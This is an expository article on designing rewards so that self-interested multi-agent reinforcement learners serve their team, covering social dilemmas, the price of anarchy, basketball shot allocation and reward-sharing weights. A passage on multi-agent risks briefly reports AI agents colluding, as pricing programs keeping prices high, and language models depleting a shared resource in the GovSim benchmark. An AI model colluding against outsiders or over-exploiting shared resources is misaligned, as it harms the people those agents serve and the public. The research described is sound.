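# Designing incentives that align individual AI agents with their team's welfare

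## Why self-interested learners can make a bad team

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is a program that observes part of its surroundings and chooses actions, such as the controller of one robot in a warehouse or one player in a simulated football match. In the basic set-up, each agent learns to raise its own score. The designer usually cares about how well the group does, and the group can do badly even when each agent is very good at raising its own score. The design problem is to choose rewards, or payments between agents, so that what each agent learns to do for itself also helps the team.

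### One stream of rewards per agent

At every time step the environment is in some state, which in a football simulation would include the positions of the players and the ball, the score and the time left. Each agent observes all or part of that state and picks an action, such as running, passing or shooting. An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action from what it observes. The agents' combined actions move the environment to its next state, and each agent then receives a numerical reward. A full run, such as one match, is called an episode, and an agent's return is the sum of its rewards over the episode. Many algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, for some γ between 0 and 1, so that a goal now counts for more than a goal later. Training shifts each policy towards actions that have been associated with higher returns.

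In this loop, only the reward an agent receives can make it selfish. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023) build that reward by mixing the agent's own reward, its team's average and the whole population's average in varying proportions. From here on, individual reward means what an agent receives for what it alone did or obtained. Team reward means a number that depends on the whole team's result and goes to every member. A "self-interested" agent is one trained only on individual reward, and the term doesn't imply a motive.

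Maximizing return is a clear goal for a single agent, but it is much less clear for several, because what each agent can earn depends on the policies of the others, which keep changing as they learn. If self-interested learners settle down at, all, one would expect them to settle at a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no single agent gains by changing its own. This is a weak guarantee, because all the agents might still do better if they changed their policies together.

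### A player who ought to pass

Suppose player A has the ball and can either shoot, scoring with probability 0.3, or pass to teammate B, who then scores with probability 0.5. If each player gets a reward of 1 for scoring a goal itself and 0 otherwise, A's expected reward is 0.3 for shooting and 0 for passing, since B would score any goal that follows a pass. So A learns to shoot, and the team scores with probability 0.3 instead of the 0.5 it would have if A passed.

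A has correctly learned that shooting maximises the reward the designer specified, so a better algorithm or longer training would only make it shoot more reliably. The designer has to change the reward instead. If a goal by either player gave both a reward of 1, A would expect 0.5 from passing and 0.3 from shooting, so it would pass.

### What counts as doing well

Calling the shot a failure assumes that the designer wants goals for the team, whoever scores them. Team welfare is the measure by which the designer judges the team, and it can be defined in more than one way. The most common definition is a sum. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines the welfare of a set of policies as the total of all agents' expected discounted returns, and calls the set jointly optimal when no other set has a higher total. When all agents receive the same reward, the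 designer hardly has to choose a measure. Every team-game method that *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) discusses is evaluated by the common reward or the win rate.

Once agents have separate rewards, a total can hide a good deal. Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, argued that no single number adequately tracks such a group, and used four. Efficiency is the sum of returns per time step. Sustainability is how late in the episode, on average, the rewards arrive. Peace measures how much of the time agents spend free of the time-outs that they can impose on one another. Equality comes from the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes:

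E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is the return of agent i and N is the number of agents. E is 1 when all returns are the same and 1/N when one agent takes everything, so a two-player team with no negative returns cannot score below 0.5. Researchers still use these measures. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) pairs the sum with equality of reward and adds an index of the same form for labour, which is lowest when a single agent does all the work. The other agents are then free riding, which means they share the benefit without doing any of the work.

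The candidates can disagree completely. For example, a team of two might play three matches in which each player receives a reward of 1 for each goal they score themselves.

| Match | Goals by A and B | Goals conceded | Sum of returns | Equality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 and 1 | 6 | 5 | 0.7 | loss |
| 2 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | draw |
| 3 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | win |

By the sum the first match is the best, by equality the second, and by the result the third.

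Training on goal difference, which also counts goals conceded, helps, but it still isn't the same as training to win. In *Thresholded Rewards*, McMillen and Veloso (2007) studied timed games, motivated by robot football, in which the outcome depends only on which side of a threshold the final score difference falls. They pointed out that the strategy with the highest expected difference need not have the highest chance of winning. McMillen (2007) observed in a research proposal that a team losing near the end should accept a worse expected score for a better chance of a win or a draw. Suppose the team is one goal down with one attack left. Sitting back leaves the score as it is. Sending everyone forward equalises with probability 0.2 and concedes another goal with probability 0.5, so the expected goal difference drops by 0.3 while the chance of a draw rises from 0 to 0.2. A designer who wants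 league points should prefer the gamble, but a reward of goal difference would teach the team to sit back.

This problem doesn't arise in the pass-or-shoot example. Passing gives a higher sum of expected returns than shooting (0.5 against 0.3), and in a tied match with seconds left it also gives the better chance of winning. Equality computed from those expected returns is 0.5 for both choices, because a single player gets the whole reward either way.

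### When every agent ends up worse off

For A itself, shooting was no mistake. A earns 0.3 by shooting and 0 by passing, and the cost falls on B and on the designer. In a social dilemma the damage goes further: each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off when all do. The textbook case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or defect. Christoffersen and colleagues use these payoffs, with the row agent's number first:

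| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting yields 0 instead of −1 if the other agent cooperates, and −2 instead of −3 if it defects. Defection is one point better in both cases, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and its total of −4 is the worst in the table. Mutual cooperation totals −2, and the outcomes where only one agent defects total −3. Experience doesn't help a pair of learners here, because each finds that defecting scores one point more whatever its partner does.

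Passing becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the two players take turns with the ball. Suppose each has the ball in half of the attacks, with the same scoring chances as before. If both always pass, each expects to score 0.25 goals per attack. If both always shoot, each expects 0.15. If one always shoots while the other always passes, the shooter expects 0.40 and the passer expects none. The greedy choice that suited A in a single attack therefore leaves both players with fewer goals over a season than if both had passed. This assumes that neither player's policy depends on what the teammate did earlier. Players that can remember when a teammate didn't pass, and respond by not passing, have more ways to sustain cooperation.

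In most tasks of interest, cooperation is not a single action but something an agent must learn to carry out over many steps. Researchers often study this with Cleanup, a grid game that Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) used with five agents in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. A river runs through one part of the map and apples grow in another. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40 per cent of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and stop growing when it reaches 40 per cent. An agent can clear waste with a cleaning beam, but earns nothing for doing so. Each episode starts with waste at the 40 per cent limit, so there are no apples to eat until an agent cleans the river. Agents can also fine one another, which takes 1 from the reward of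 the agent imposing the fine and 50 from that of the agent it hits.

An agent does better to stay among the apples as long as someone else is cleaning, but if every agent stays there, they all earn zero. Hughes and colleagues trained agents on individual reward with a standard algorithm, and the agents failed to reach a good outcome for the group. They attribute this to two difficulties. The first is collective action, since each agent is tempted to leave the work to others. The second is that apples that grow because of cleaning appear many steps later, on another part of the map, and quite possibly in front of another agent, so a learner struggles to connect them to the cleaning even when it would have increased its own reward.

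When Hughes and colleagues changed the rewards so that agents lost points for being ahead of the others, some groups found a productive arrangement in which two agents consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. These groups earned a high total reward but divided the labour very unevenly, so whether they count as good teams depends on the welfare measure.

### The field of cooperative AI

Research on these problems is older than the name "cooperative AI". In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) cite simulations of interacting agents from the 1970s and 1980s, and credit Kraus with arguing in 1997 for studying mixed motives as well as common goals. In the same paper, written for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, they proposed cooperative AI as a field of AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve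 their joint welfare.

Dafoe and colleagues argued that machine learning had put too much effort into games such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss, leaving no reason to cooperate. A rough count of citations, with papers sorted by keyword, supported this. Around 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics. Dafoe and colleagues place pure conflict at one end of a scale, pure common interest at the other, and mixed motives in the broad range between them. Players in a simulated football team trained only on team reward have pure common interest with each other and are in conflict with their opponents. If the same players are rewarded for their own goals instead, they have mixed motives even towards their teammates.

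The Cooperative AI Foundation, announced in a *Nature* commentary in May 2021, started with a $15 million commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit; the foundation now names Macroscopic Ventures as the backer of that sum. It funds research, workshops and doctoral fellowships. Its first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), surveys what can go wrong among many advanced agents and sorts the failures by the agents' objectives. Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same objective. Conflict is failure among agents with different objectives, and it includes social dilemmas. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, as when pricing programs keep prices high.

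Conflict is the failure that better incentives address most directly, and it also occurs outside grid games. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark called GovSim, in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of runs. Those models are long out of date, so the figure can't be applied to current ones, but they often depleted the resource even though nobody had trained them on a selfish reward in that game.

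Good incentives don't prevent every team failure, because agents with the same goal can still miscoordinate. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a language model on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Although both copies had the same aim, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the fine-tuning. Changing either car's payoff would not have helped it predict which way the other was about to turn.

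### One designer or many owners

The remedies available for conflict between agents depend on who controls their rewards. When one laboratory trains all eleven players of a simulated side, it can set each player's reward however it likes. For example, it can make one player's reward depend partly on the goals a teammate scores, without needing either player's agreement. Hammond and colleagues call this the single-principal case, a principal being the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Most multi-agent systems in use are of this kind, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* (June 2026), but agents from different principals are beginning to meet on shared infrastructure.

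When agents have several owners, nobody has the authority to rewrite every agent's reward. Radke and colleagues note that fully shared reward may be impossible among agents from different manufacturers, and Hammond and colleagues judge that changing agents' objectives is unlikely to help when private, self-interested actors develop the agents independently. If one firm owns A and another owns B, A's owner has no reason to accept a reward that makes A pass and earn nothing. B's owner has to make passing worthwhile for A, for instance through a contract that gives A a share of the reward from B's goals. Each owner must expect to do at least as well under the arrangement as without it, a condition that a single designer can ignore. Owners may also prefer not to reveal what they know about their agents, such as how often B really scores.

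Dafoe and colleagues make a related distinction between the planner's perspective, which concerns rules and institutions that raise the welfare of a whole population, and the individual's, which concerns how one agent can reach its own goals among others. A planner does not have to own the agents. The host of a tournament for mixed teams, with players from several laboratories, sets the rules and the prize money but trains nobody. The host can pay for passes but cannot decide how much weight a laboratory gives that money when it trains its player.

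## Measuring the gap between individual and team incentives

Before changing anything, both a laboratory that sets every player's reward and a tournament host who can only offer prizes need to know how much the team is losing because of its incentives. Poor results alone don't show this, because a team can also fail when its players have not yet learned the game, or when repeatedly making the choice that looks best in each attack works poorly over a whole match. Dividing the reward differently may not fix either problem.

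### Ten drivers and two roads

The usual measure of the loss is the price of anarchy, which compares what a group gets when its members choose for themselves with what it would get under the best joint plan. Skinner (2011), in *The price of anarchy in basketball*, explains it with a traffic example. Ten drivers travel from A to B by either a highway or an alley. The highway always takes 10 minutes. The alley takes as many minutes as there are cars in it, from 1 minute for a lone car to 10 minutes for all ten. The alley is never slower than the highway, so all ten drivers take it and the average trip lasts 10 minutes. This is a Nash equilibrium because no driver can shorten the trip by switching alone.

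If x drivers take the highway instead, the average trip in minutes is

x + (10 − x)² / 10

The average travel time is lowest at x = 5, where five drivers take 10 minutes and five take 5 minutes, for an average of 7.5. Skinner defines the price of anarchy as the difference between the equilibrium average and the best average, here 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 minutes, or a third of the best average. Other writers use the ratio, 10/7.5 or about 1.33. If a game has several equilibria, the worst one is used by convention. This matters here because nine cars in the alley and one on the highway is also an equilibrium, with an average of 9.1 minutes.

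The even split doesn't last unless something enforces it. A driver who leaves the highway for the alley cuts their own trip from 10 minutes to 6, but makes the trip a minute longer for each of the five drivers already there, so the driver saves 4 minutes while the others lose 5 in total.

### A star who shoots too often

Skinner treated a basketball team's possessions as the cars and its players as the roads. A player's shots become less efficient as he takes more of them, partly because the defence learns to expect them. Skinner measured efficiency by true shooting percentage, which is half the points scored per shot, adjusted for free throws. He used the career of the guard Ray Allen to estimate an efficiency of 0.75 − 0.62x, where x is the fraction of the team's shots that Allen takes while on court. In the model, Allen has four weaker teammates, each with a constant efficiency of 0.5.

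Suppose the team always takes the best shot available. Allen then keeps shooting for as long as his efficiency is above 0.5, which is until he takes about 40 per cent of the shots. At that point everyone scores at 0.5, so the team's efficiency is 0.500, exactly what it would be without him. The team's efficiency for any x is

F(x) = x(0.75 − 0.62x) + (1 − x)(0.5) = 0.5 + 0.25x − 0.62x²

and its maximum is at x = 0.202, where F is 0.525. Allen should take about a fifth of the shots, the same as anyone else, although he scores at 0.625 when he does. The price of anarchy is 0.025. For comparison, the standard deviation between NBA teams in the 2008–09 season was 0.016.

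The best-shot rule goes wrong because it compares players' average efficiency instead of their marginal efficiency, which is what one more shot adds. If Allen takes 40 of 100 shots, he scores on the equivalent of 20.08 of them. If he takes 41, his efficiency on all of them drops slightly, and the total is 20.33. The extra shot adds about 0.25, but a teammate taking it would have added 0.5. When Allen takes 20.2% of the shots (x = 0.202), an extra shot by him also adds 0.5, so moving shots between players no longer helps.

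*Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (Skinner and Goldman, 2015) states the general rule that under the best strategy, all options have the same marginal efficiency. In its example, three-point shots from the corner yield 2(1 − p) points on average when they make up a fraction p of all shots, and everything else yields 1 point. Equalizing the averages would mean taking half of all shots from the corner, for 1 point per possession. The best fraction is a quarter, which gives 1.125. The corner shot then yields 1.5 points against 1 for the alternatives, and an analyst who saw only those two averages would wrongly recommend more corner shots. Similarly, a striker in a simulated football team who converts more of his chances than his teammates do isn't necessarily shooting too rarely.

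### When losing a good player helps

Closing a road can speed up traffic, an effect known as Braess's paradox. Allen's absence makes no difference to the short-sighted team in the first model, but Skinner also constructed a play in which losing a player helps. In this play, one guard drives to the basket well, succeeding with probability 1 − 0.5x when the team uses his drive a fraction x of the time, but his chance of finishing is always 0.5. The other guard has the opposite strengths, with a 0.5 chance of driving successfully and a 1 − 0.5x chance of finishing. After the drive, a centre who is a fair finisher can receive the ball and either shoot or pass to the guard who didn't drive.

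If the team picks the best option at every step, the first guard always drives, and his success rate falls to 0.5. He always passes to the centre, who takes a third of the shots and leaves the rest to the second guard. Both score on two thirds of their shots, so the play succeeds 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.33 of the time. Without the centre, each guard has to finish his own drive. They split the drives equally, and the play succeeds 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 of the time. Removing the centre helps because the team stops overusing its best drive. He is still worth having, since the best plan with him succeeds 0.43 of the time.

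If a team's results improve after a designer removes one agent, the designer shouldn't be quick to blame that agent, because the other agents may have been using it badly.

### How far the basketball evidence goes

Skinner offered these numbers as an argument for plausibility and warned that no hard statistical evidence supported them. The weak point is the skill curve, which relates a player's efficiency to his share of the shots. Allen's curve has one data point per season and leaves out his first three seasons, when he was still improving. Players also age and change teammates, and coaches give more shots to players who are in form, so the slope may not show what would happen if the same player shot more next week. Most players' shares vary too little to draw a curve. The model also assumes that the defence always responds to heavy use of a player in the same way, although a real defence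 can choose whom to guard.

Later work hasn't removed the difficulty. Skinner and Goldman describe an attempt by Goldman and Rao to infer the curves from how players shoot as the shot clock runs down, but still call robust measurement a prominent challenge. A columnist in FanSided's *Freelance Friday* (2016) suspected that NBA teams over-use their best options, but said nobody had proved it rigorously. Singh (2023), in *Optimizing performance in Basketball*, fitted a line to one season of data for each Washington Wizards player and calculated the best division of shots for every possible five-player lineup. Among regular starters, this division beat giving most shots to the best shooter by 2 per cent and equal shares by 9 per cent. But those percentages are calculated from the fitted lines, and no team has tried the plan.

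*Measuring Spatial Allocative Efficiency in Basketball* (Sandholtz, Mortensen and Bornn, 2019), the largest of these studies, used 224,567 shots from the 2016–17 NBA season to estimate how well each player shoots from each part of the court. It then reassigned each line-up's shots so that the best shooter at a spot took the most shots there, the second best took the second most, and so on. A line-up's "points lost" are the points this would add. Each point lost was associated with about 0.6 fewer points actually scored (95 per cent interval 0.17 to 1.08). By that estimate, Houston gave up about 1 point a game and Washington more than 3.

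These figures show that the allocation of shots is related to scoring, but they can't confirm Skinner's model, because Sandholtz and colleagues assume a player's accuracy stays the same however often he shoots. Their method can therefore recommend more shots for a star when Skinner would recommend fewer. It also gives players no credit for creating chances for teammates. For example, it suggested that Russell Westbrook should take more three-pointers from the corner, although many of those shots existed only because he had drawn the defenders away and passed. League-wide trends fit Skinner's account better. Paine observes in *NBA Offenses Got More Efficient by Giving Fewer Shots* that scoring efficiency rose while the most efficient players' share of possessions fell, but many other things changed over the same years.

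### Short-sighted or selfish

Skinner doubted that "Nash equilibrium" was the right term for his basketball team. The ten drivers each want a short trip for themselves, but the five players in the model share one objective, and none of them shoots to improve his own statistics. The team loses efficiency because it judges each possession without considering the effect on later ones.

Giving every player the team reward would not help Skinner's team, which already acts on it. If each training episode is a single attack against a fixed defence, agents that share the reward for every goal equally will still learn to over-use the star, because the harm appears only after the defence has adjusted. They need to train against opponents that adapt, in episodes long enough to include that harm.

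A rule change in the NBA shows how much real basketball players' own interests can matter. A player who holds the ball as a quarter runs out can try a very long shot, or "heave", which almost never goes in but can only help the team. Until the 2025–26 season, a miss counted against the player's shooting percentage, and some contracts pay bonuses for that percentage, according to CBS Sports' *Richard Jefferson denounces cowardly NBA rule change*. Under the new rule, a miss counts only against the team's percentage. Kemper and Liptack, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Incentives matter, installment #1637* (2026), found that players took 58 per cent of such chances before the change and 94 per cent after it. Efficient shooters and players in the last year of a contract had been the most reluctant. The rule does not apply to the fourth quarter, and a comparison with that quarter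 confirmed that the increase was sharp and immediate.

Passing is harder to study because it affects more than a player's statistics. In *Selfish Play Increases during High-Stakes NBA Games*, Uhlmann and Barnes (2014) found 0.59 assists per basket in the regular season and 0.54 in the playoffs, where winning matters most. Among 131 players with new contracts, each extra basket was associated with about $22,000 more in later salary and each assist with about $6,000 less. The salary result for assists is only suggestive (p = 0.08), and tougher playoff defences might account for some of the fall in passing, though Uhlmann and Barnes tried to control for that. The heave is better evidence because the rule changed one individual incentive without changing the team's interest.

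### How much reward agents can keep

The price of anarchy measures how much a group loses, but says nothing about how hard the problem is to fix. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, proposed a measure of that. Suppose each of n agents keeps a fraction s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent i then receives

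r′ᵢ = s·rᵢ + ((1 − s)/(n − 1)) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ

The self-interest level, s*, is the largest fraction of their own rewards that agents can keep while cooperation remains the best choice for each of them, whatever the others do. A value near 1 means a little sharing is enough. With n agents, the lowest possible value is 1/n, at which every agent receives an equal share of the total.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, defecting raises an agent's reward by 1 and reduces the other agent's by 2, whichever choice the other makes. After sharing, the defector gains s from its own reward and loses 2(1 − s) from its share of the other's. Cooperating is better when 2(1 − s) > s, or s < 2/3. Each agent can therefore keep at most two thirds of its own reward without making defection better. At exactly two thirds, it is indifferent, because defecting against a cooperator yields 2/3 × 0 + 1/3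 × (−3) = −1, the same as cooperating.

The same calculation applies to the football version, in which two players take turns with the ball. A player who always shoots instead of always passing scores 0.15 more goals per attack, while the teammate scores 0.25 fewer. Setting 0.15s equal to 0.25(1 − s) gives s* = 0.625, so at least three eighths of each player's reward has to come from the teammate's goals.

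More generally, let d be what an agent gains by defecting in a game of this kind and c the total harm to the others. Willis and colleagues show that

s* = c / (c + d(n − 1))

Suppose two agents each earn c if both cooperate and d if both defect. If c is 100 and d is 1, mutual defection loses 99 per cent of the reward the pair could have earned, yet each agent can keep 99 per cent of its own reward and still prefer to cooperate. If c is 1.1 and d is 1, mutual defection loses only about 9 per cent, but each agent must give away almost half its reward before it prefers to cooperate. A larger loss can be easier to prevent, so a designer should measure both the loss and the share of reward that agents must give away.

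When the benefit of cooperation is spread over the whole group, agents in larger teams have to share more of their rewards to make cooperation worthwhile. With c = 2 and d = 1, each member of a team of eleven could keep only a sixth of its rewards. Agents can sometimes keep more by sharing unequally. Willis and colleagues describe three agents in a ring, where each agent's cooperation helps only one other. If everyone shares equally, each can keep 3/5 of its rewards. If each shares only with the agent whose cooperation helps it, each can keep 3/4.

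Nobody can write down such payoffs for a full match, so the measure has to be estimated through training. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents on individual reward alone, then lowered s step by step and continued training. They took s* to be the highest value of s at which total reward was not significantly below the best they had measured. This is a demanding test because the agents start with selfish policies and have to abandon behaviour that used to earn them reward. In Commons Harvest, where seven agents pick apples that stop regrowing once a patch is bare, the average total reward was 295 at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29. At s = 0.29, an agent still weights its own reward about two and a half times as heavily as that of any one other agent. For a seven-agent version of Cleanup, the estimate of s* was between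 0.25 and 0.29. These thresholds are approximate because each setting had only five training runs.

In a third game, agents could eat mushrooms that rewarded only the eater or mushrooms that rewarded everyone. Sharing reward didn't help, even though the game looked like a social dilemma. Willis and colleagues then mixed cooperative and selfish policies in every proportion and recorded the reward each kind received. Agents generally got more reward for themselves by cooperating, because the mushrooms that reward everyone multiply when eaten and other agents later eat the new ones. Agents trained from scratch didn't learn this because the benefit arrived many steps later, so the problem was their learning rather than their incentives.

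### Retraining one player on its own reward

The same ideas suggest a test that needs less computation and works on a team that is already trained. This test is a proposal, not an established benchmark. The designer freezes every policy and runs enough matches to measure each member's individual reward and the team's welfare. One member then trains further on its individual reward alone while its teammates stay frozen. Finally, the designer runs the matches again and compares the member's gain with the team's loss.

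When the two players who take turns with the ball always pass, retraining A on its own goals teaches it to shoot every time. A gains 0.15 goals per attack and the team's total drops by 0.10, so B loses 0.25, and the formula again gives 0.625. If one member of an eleven-player side gains 0.1 goals per match and the team loses 0.2, the others lose 0.3 in total, and s is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1 × 10), or about 0.23. Such a result is at best an upper estimate of s*, because it considers one member's departure from one set of policies, and other situations may call for more sharing. The formula also requires the member's gain and the team's loss to be in the same units, so a designer who judges the team by its win rate can't use it but can still report the two side by side.

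The comparison needs a control, because extra training can change a player regardless of the reward. A second copy of the same player should train for the same amount of time on the original reward. The designer should repeat the procedure with several random seeds and with players in different positions, since a goalkeeper and a striker are unlikely to have the same incentive to act against the team's interest.

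If the member gains and the team loses, their incentives conflict. If both gain, the original policies were not the best joint plan, and more training may help more than a new reward. If the member gains nothing, there may be no conflict, or the retraining may have failed to find a policy that benefits the member, as happened with the learners in the mushroom game. Retraining from a different starting policy helps distinguish these two possibilities.

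Retraining one member shows its incentive to put its own reward first, but to see the result when everyone does so, the designer has to retrain all the members together on individual reward. In the passing example, each member would end up with 0.15, for a total of 0.30 instead of 0.50, and that difference estimates the price of anarchy. The opponents also need some training, because a player who shoots at every chance can keep scoring against a fixed defence at a rate that adapting opponents would soon reduce. The test would then understate the team's loss.

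## Choosing how much reward teammates share

If retraining shows that a player gains by acting against its team, a designer who controls the rewards can make part of that player's reward depend on what its teammates achieve. The usual method blends two rewards:

training reward = (1 − w) × own reward + w × team mean

The team mean is the average of all members' individual rewards, including the player's own. The sharing weight w runs from 0, where each player learns only from its own reward, to 1, where all teammates receive the same reward.

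### The weight that makes a player pass

In the pass-or-shoot example, A scores with probability 0.3 by shooting, and B scores with probability 0.5 if A passes. In a team of n players, a goal adds 1/n to the team mean no matter who scores it. Shooting therefore gives A an expected training reward of 0.3(1 − w) + 0.3w/n, and passing gives 0.5w/n. Passing is better when

0.2w/n > 0.3(1 − w), which rearranges to w > 3n/(3n + 2)

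So A passes only if w exceeds 0.75 in a team of two, 0.88 in a team of five and 0.94 in a team of eleven.

The threshold rises with team size because a teammate's goal is worth less to A, relative to its own, in a larger team. A's own goal is worth 1 − w + w/n to A, and a teammate's is worth w/n. Since A gives up a 0.3 chance of scoring to give B a 0.5 chance, a teammate's goal has to be worth more than 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent, of A's own. At w = 0.8, it is worth 67 per cent of A's own in a team of two but only 27 per cent in a team of eleven.

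Each player gets back some of what it puts into the pool, so the fraction of its own reward that it keeps, which the previous section called s, is 1 − w + w/n. At the threshold weight of 0.94 for eleven players, A still keeps a seventh of its own reward, compared with an eleventh under full sharing.

If the team term is the sum of the members' rewards instead of the mean, team size no longer affects A's choice. A gets 0.3(1 − w) + 0.3w = 0.3 from shooting and 0.5w from passing, so A passes when w exceeds 0.6. But the rewards no longer add up to what the team scored. With eleven players and w = 0.6, the scorer of a goal gets 1 and the other ten get 0.6 each, for a total of 7. In a simulator, this requires at most some retuning of the learning algorithm, but a tournament host who pays in money would have to fund the extra 6.

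In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, the game theorists Apt and Schäfer (2011) used the sum version to measure the smallest fraction of the group's total welfare that each player must receive, on top of its own reward, for a best outcome to become an equilibrium. For A this fraction is 1.5, which is the same condition as before, since 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. They found that the fraction is infinite for some games, including a tragedy of the commons, which means that any weight on players' own rewards, however small, keeps the best outcome from being an equilibrium.

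Some current methods for teams of language-model agents also combine team and individual rewards. *MAS-OPD* (2026) describes a reward that adds the team's score to a score for each agent's role, with equal weight. Under the same rule, A would still shoot, because the expected reward is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 for shooting and 0.5 for passing. But a role score may measure something that doesn't compete with the team's result, such as whether an agent's own work passes a check, in which case equal weights do no harm.

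When agents work towards a single answer, the sum or mean of their individual rewards may not be a suitable team reward. *s³* (2026), a method for training groups of language-model agents, counts a problem as solved if at least one agent reaches the correct final answer, and deducts up to a quarter of the reward based on how much text the team generated. A sum would give a larger team more reward for success simply because it has more agents. With a mean, every extra agent with the correct answer would raise the reward, so the agents would tend to work alone and then debate until they agreed.

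### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

The best-known use of the blending formula is OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019. Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) call the sharing weight "team spirit" in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They started it at 0.3 and raised it to 1.0 during training. In a second training run, called Rerun, they stopped at 0.8.

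The team spirit weight affected only part of the reward. Each hero was rewarded for the gold, experience and health it gained, and the weight determined how much of that reward its teammates shared. Every hero received the full reward for winning the game or destroying an enemy tower, whatever the weight.

Berner and colleagues wanted to end at a weight of 1 because they cared only about the team's success. They began lower because a hero that is rewarded for another hero's actions has a harder time telling which of its own actions were good. A learning algorithm uses a sample of games to estimate the gradient, which is the direction in which to adjust the policy, and this estimate varies from one sample to the next. Berner and colleagues found that a low weight reduced this variance early in training, which gave each hero a clearer signal while it was learning to move and fight.

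A simplified calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the players' rewards fluctuate independently and by equal amounts, and a player tries an action that changes only its own reward. Let k be the weight the player puts on each teammate's reward divided by the weight it puts on its own. In a team of n players, it needs 1 + (n − 1)k² times as many samples to detect the change as it would if it received only its own reward. In a team of five, that is about 2 per cent more samples at w = 0.3, 1.8 times as many at w = 0.8 and five times as many at w = 1.

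Passing is different because its benefit appears in a teammate's reward. For A, the advantage of passing over shooting is proportional to 0.5k − 0.3, which is zero at the threshold and grows faster than the noise as w rises. Under the same assumptions, full sharing is therefore the best setting for learning to pass and the worst for learning to shoot straight. Starting with a low weight and raising it lets players learn individual skills first.

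The published comparison of weights covers only the early part of training. Berner and colleagues measured skill with a rating on which random play scores 0, a simple hand-written program scores about 105, and the version that beat the champions scores 254. Agents with a weight of 0 learned fastest up to a rating of 125, but a weight of 0.5 did best at ratings of 150 and 175. They hypothesized that a weight of 1 would be best later on, but the comparison did not test this.

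They also subtracted the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward. The two teams' rewards then add up to zero, so a team gains nothing if both sides collect the same amount of gold. In five-a-side football, each player would lose 0.2 for every goal their team conceded. This loss is the same at any sharing weight, so even a player trained with w = 0 has some reason to defend, though preventing a goal is worth only a fifth as much to it as scoring one.

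### Sharing with a few or with everyone

OpenAI Five had one pool of reward for each side, but a designer can also divide a large group into smaller teams that share among themselves. The credo model of Radke and colleagues covers both arrangements. An agent's training reward is

ψ × own reward + φ × team mean + ω × population mean

where the three weights add up to 1. The teams are parts of one population and do not compete. With φ = 0, this is the blending formula again, with w equal to ω.

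The researchers first tested the model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 25 agents in five teams of five. An agent that cooperates lowers its own payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. In each round, an agent meets a teammate with probability ν and sees only which team its partner belongs to. The researchers fixed b at 5 and tried c values of 1, 2 and 3 and ν values of 0.06, 0.2 and 0.5, with 21 combinations of weights and five training runs for each.

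Agents defected against everyone when trained only on their own reward and cooperated with everyone when trained only on the population's mean reward. With c = 1 and ν = 0.2, agents trained only on their team's mean reward soon cooperated with their teammates. Surprisingly, almost all of them also cooperated with outsiders, whose rewards they did not share.

To see whether agents had a reason to cooperate, one can work out the condition from the payoffs. An agent that cooperates loses c. Radke and colleagues treat shared reward as an average over the two players in a match, so cooperating changes the population term by (b − c)/2. The team term changes by (b − c)/2 if the partner is a teammate and by −c otherwise, and the average of these is (ν(b + c) − 2c)/2. Cooperation therefore pays at least as well as defection when

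φ(ν(b + c) − 2c)/2 + ω(b − c)/2 ≥ ψc

The first term of the paper's inequality, φ(ν − 2c/(b + c)), is too small by a factor of (b + c)/2. The derivation in the appendix is correct until it doubles the team term and divides it by b + c without doing the same to the other terms. The error makes no difference for agents with all their weight on the team, because only the sign of the term matters then, but it does affect agents that divide their weight between self and team. With c = 1 and ν = 0.5, these agents can put up to 1/3 of their weight on self before defection becomes the better choice. The printed inequality gives a limit of 1/7, which is why the paper describes defection as the better choice at a self weight of 0.2.

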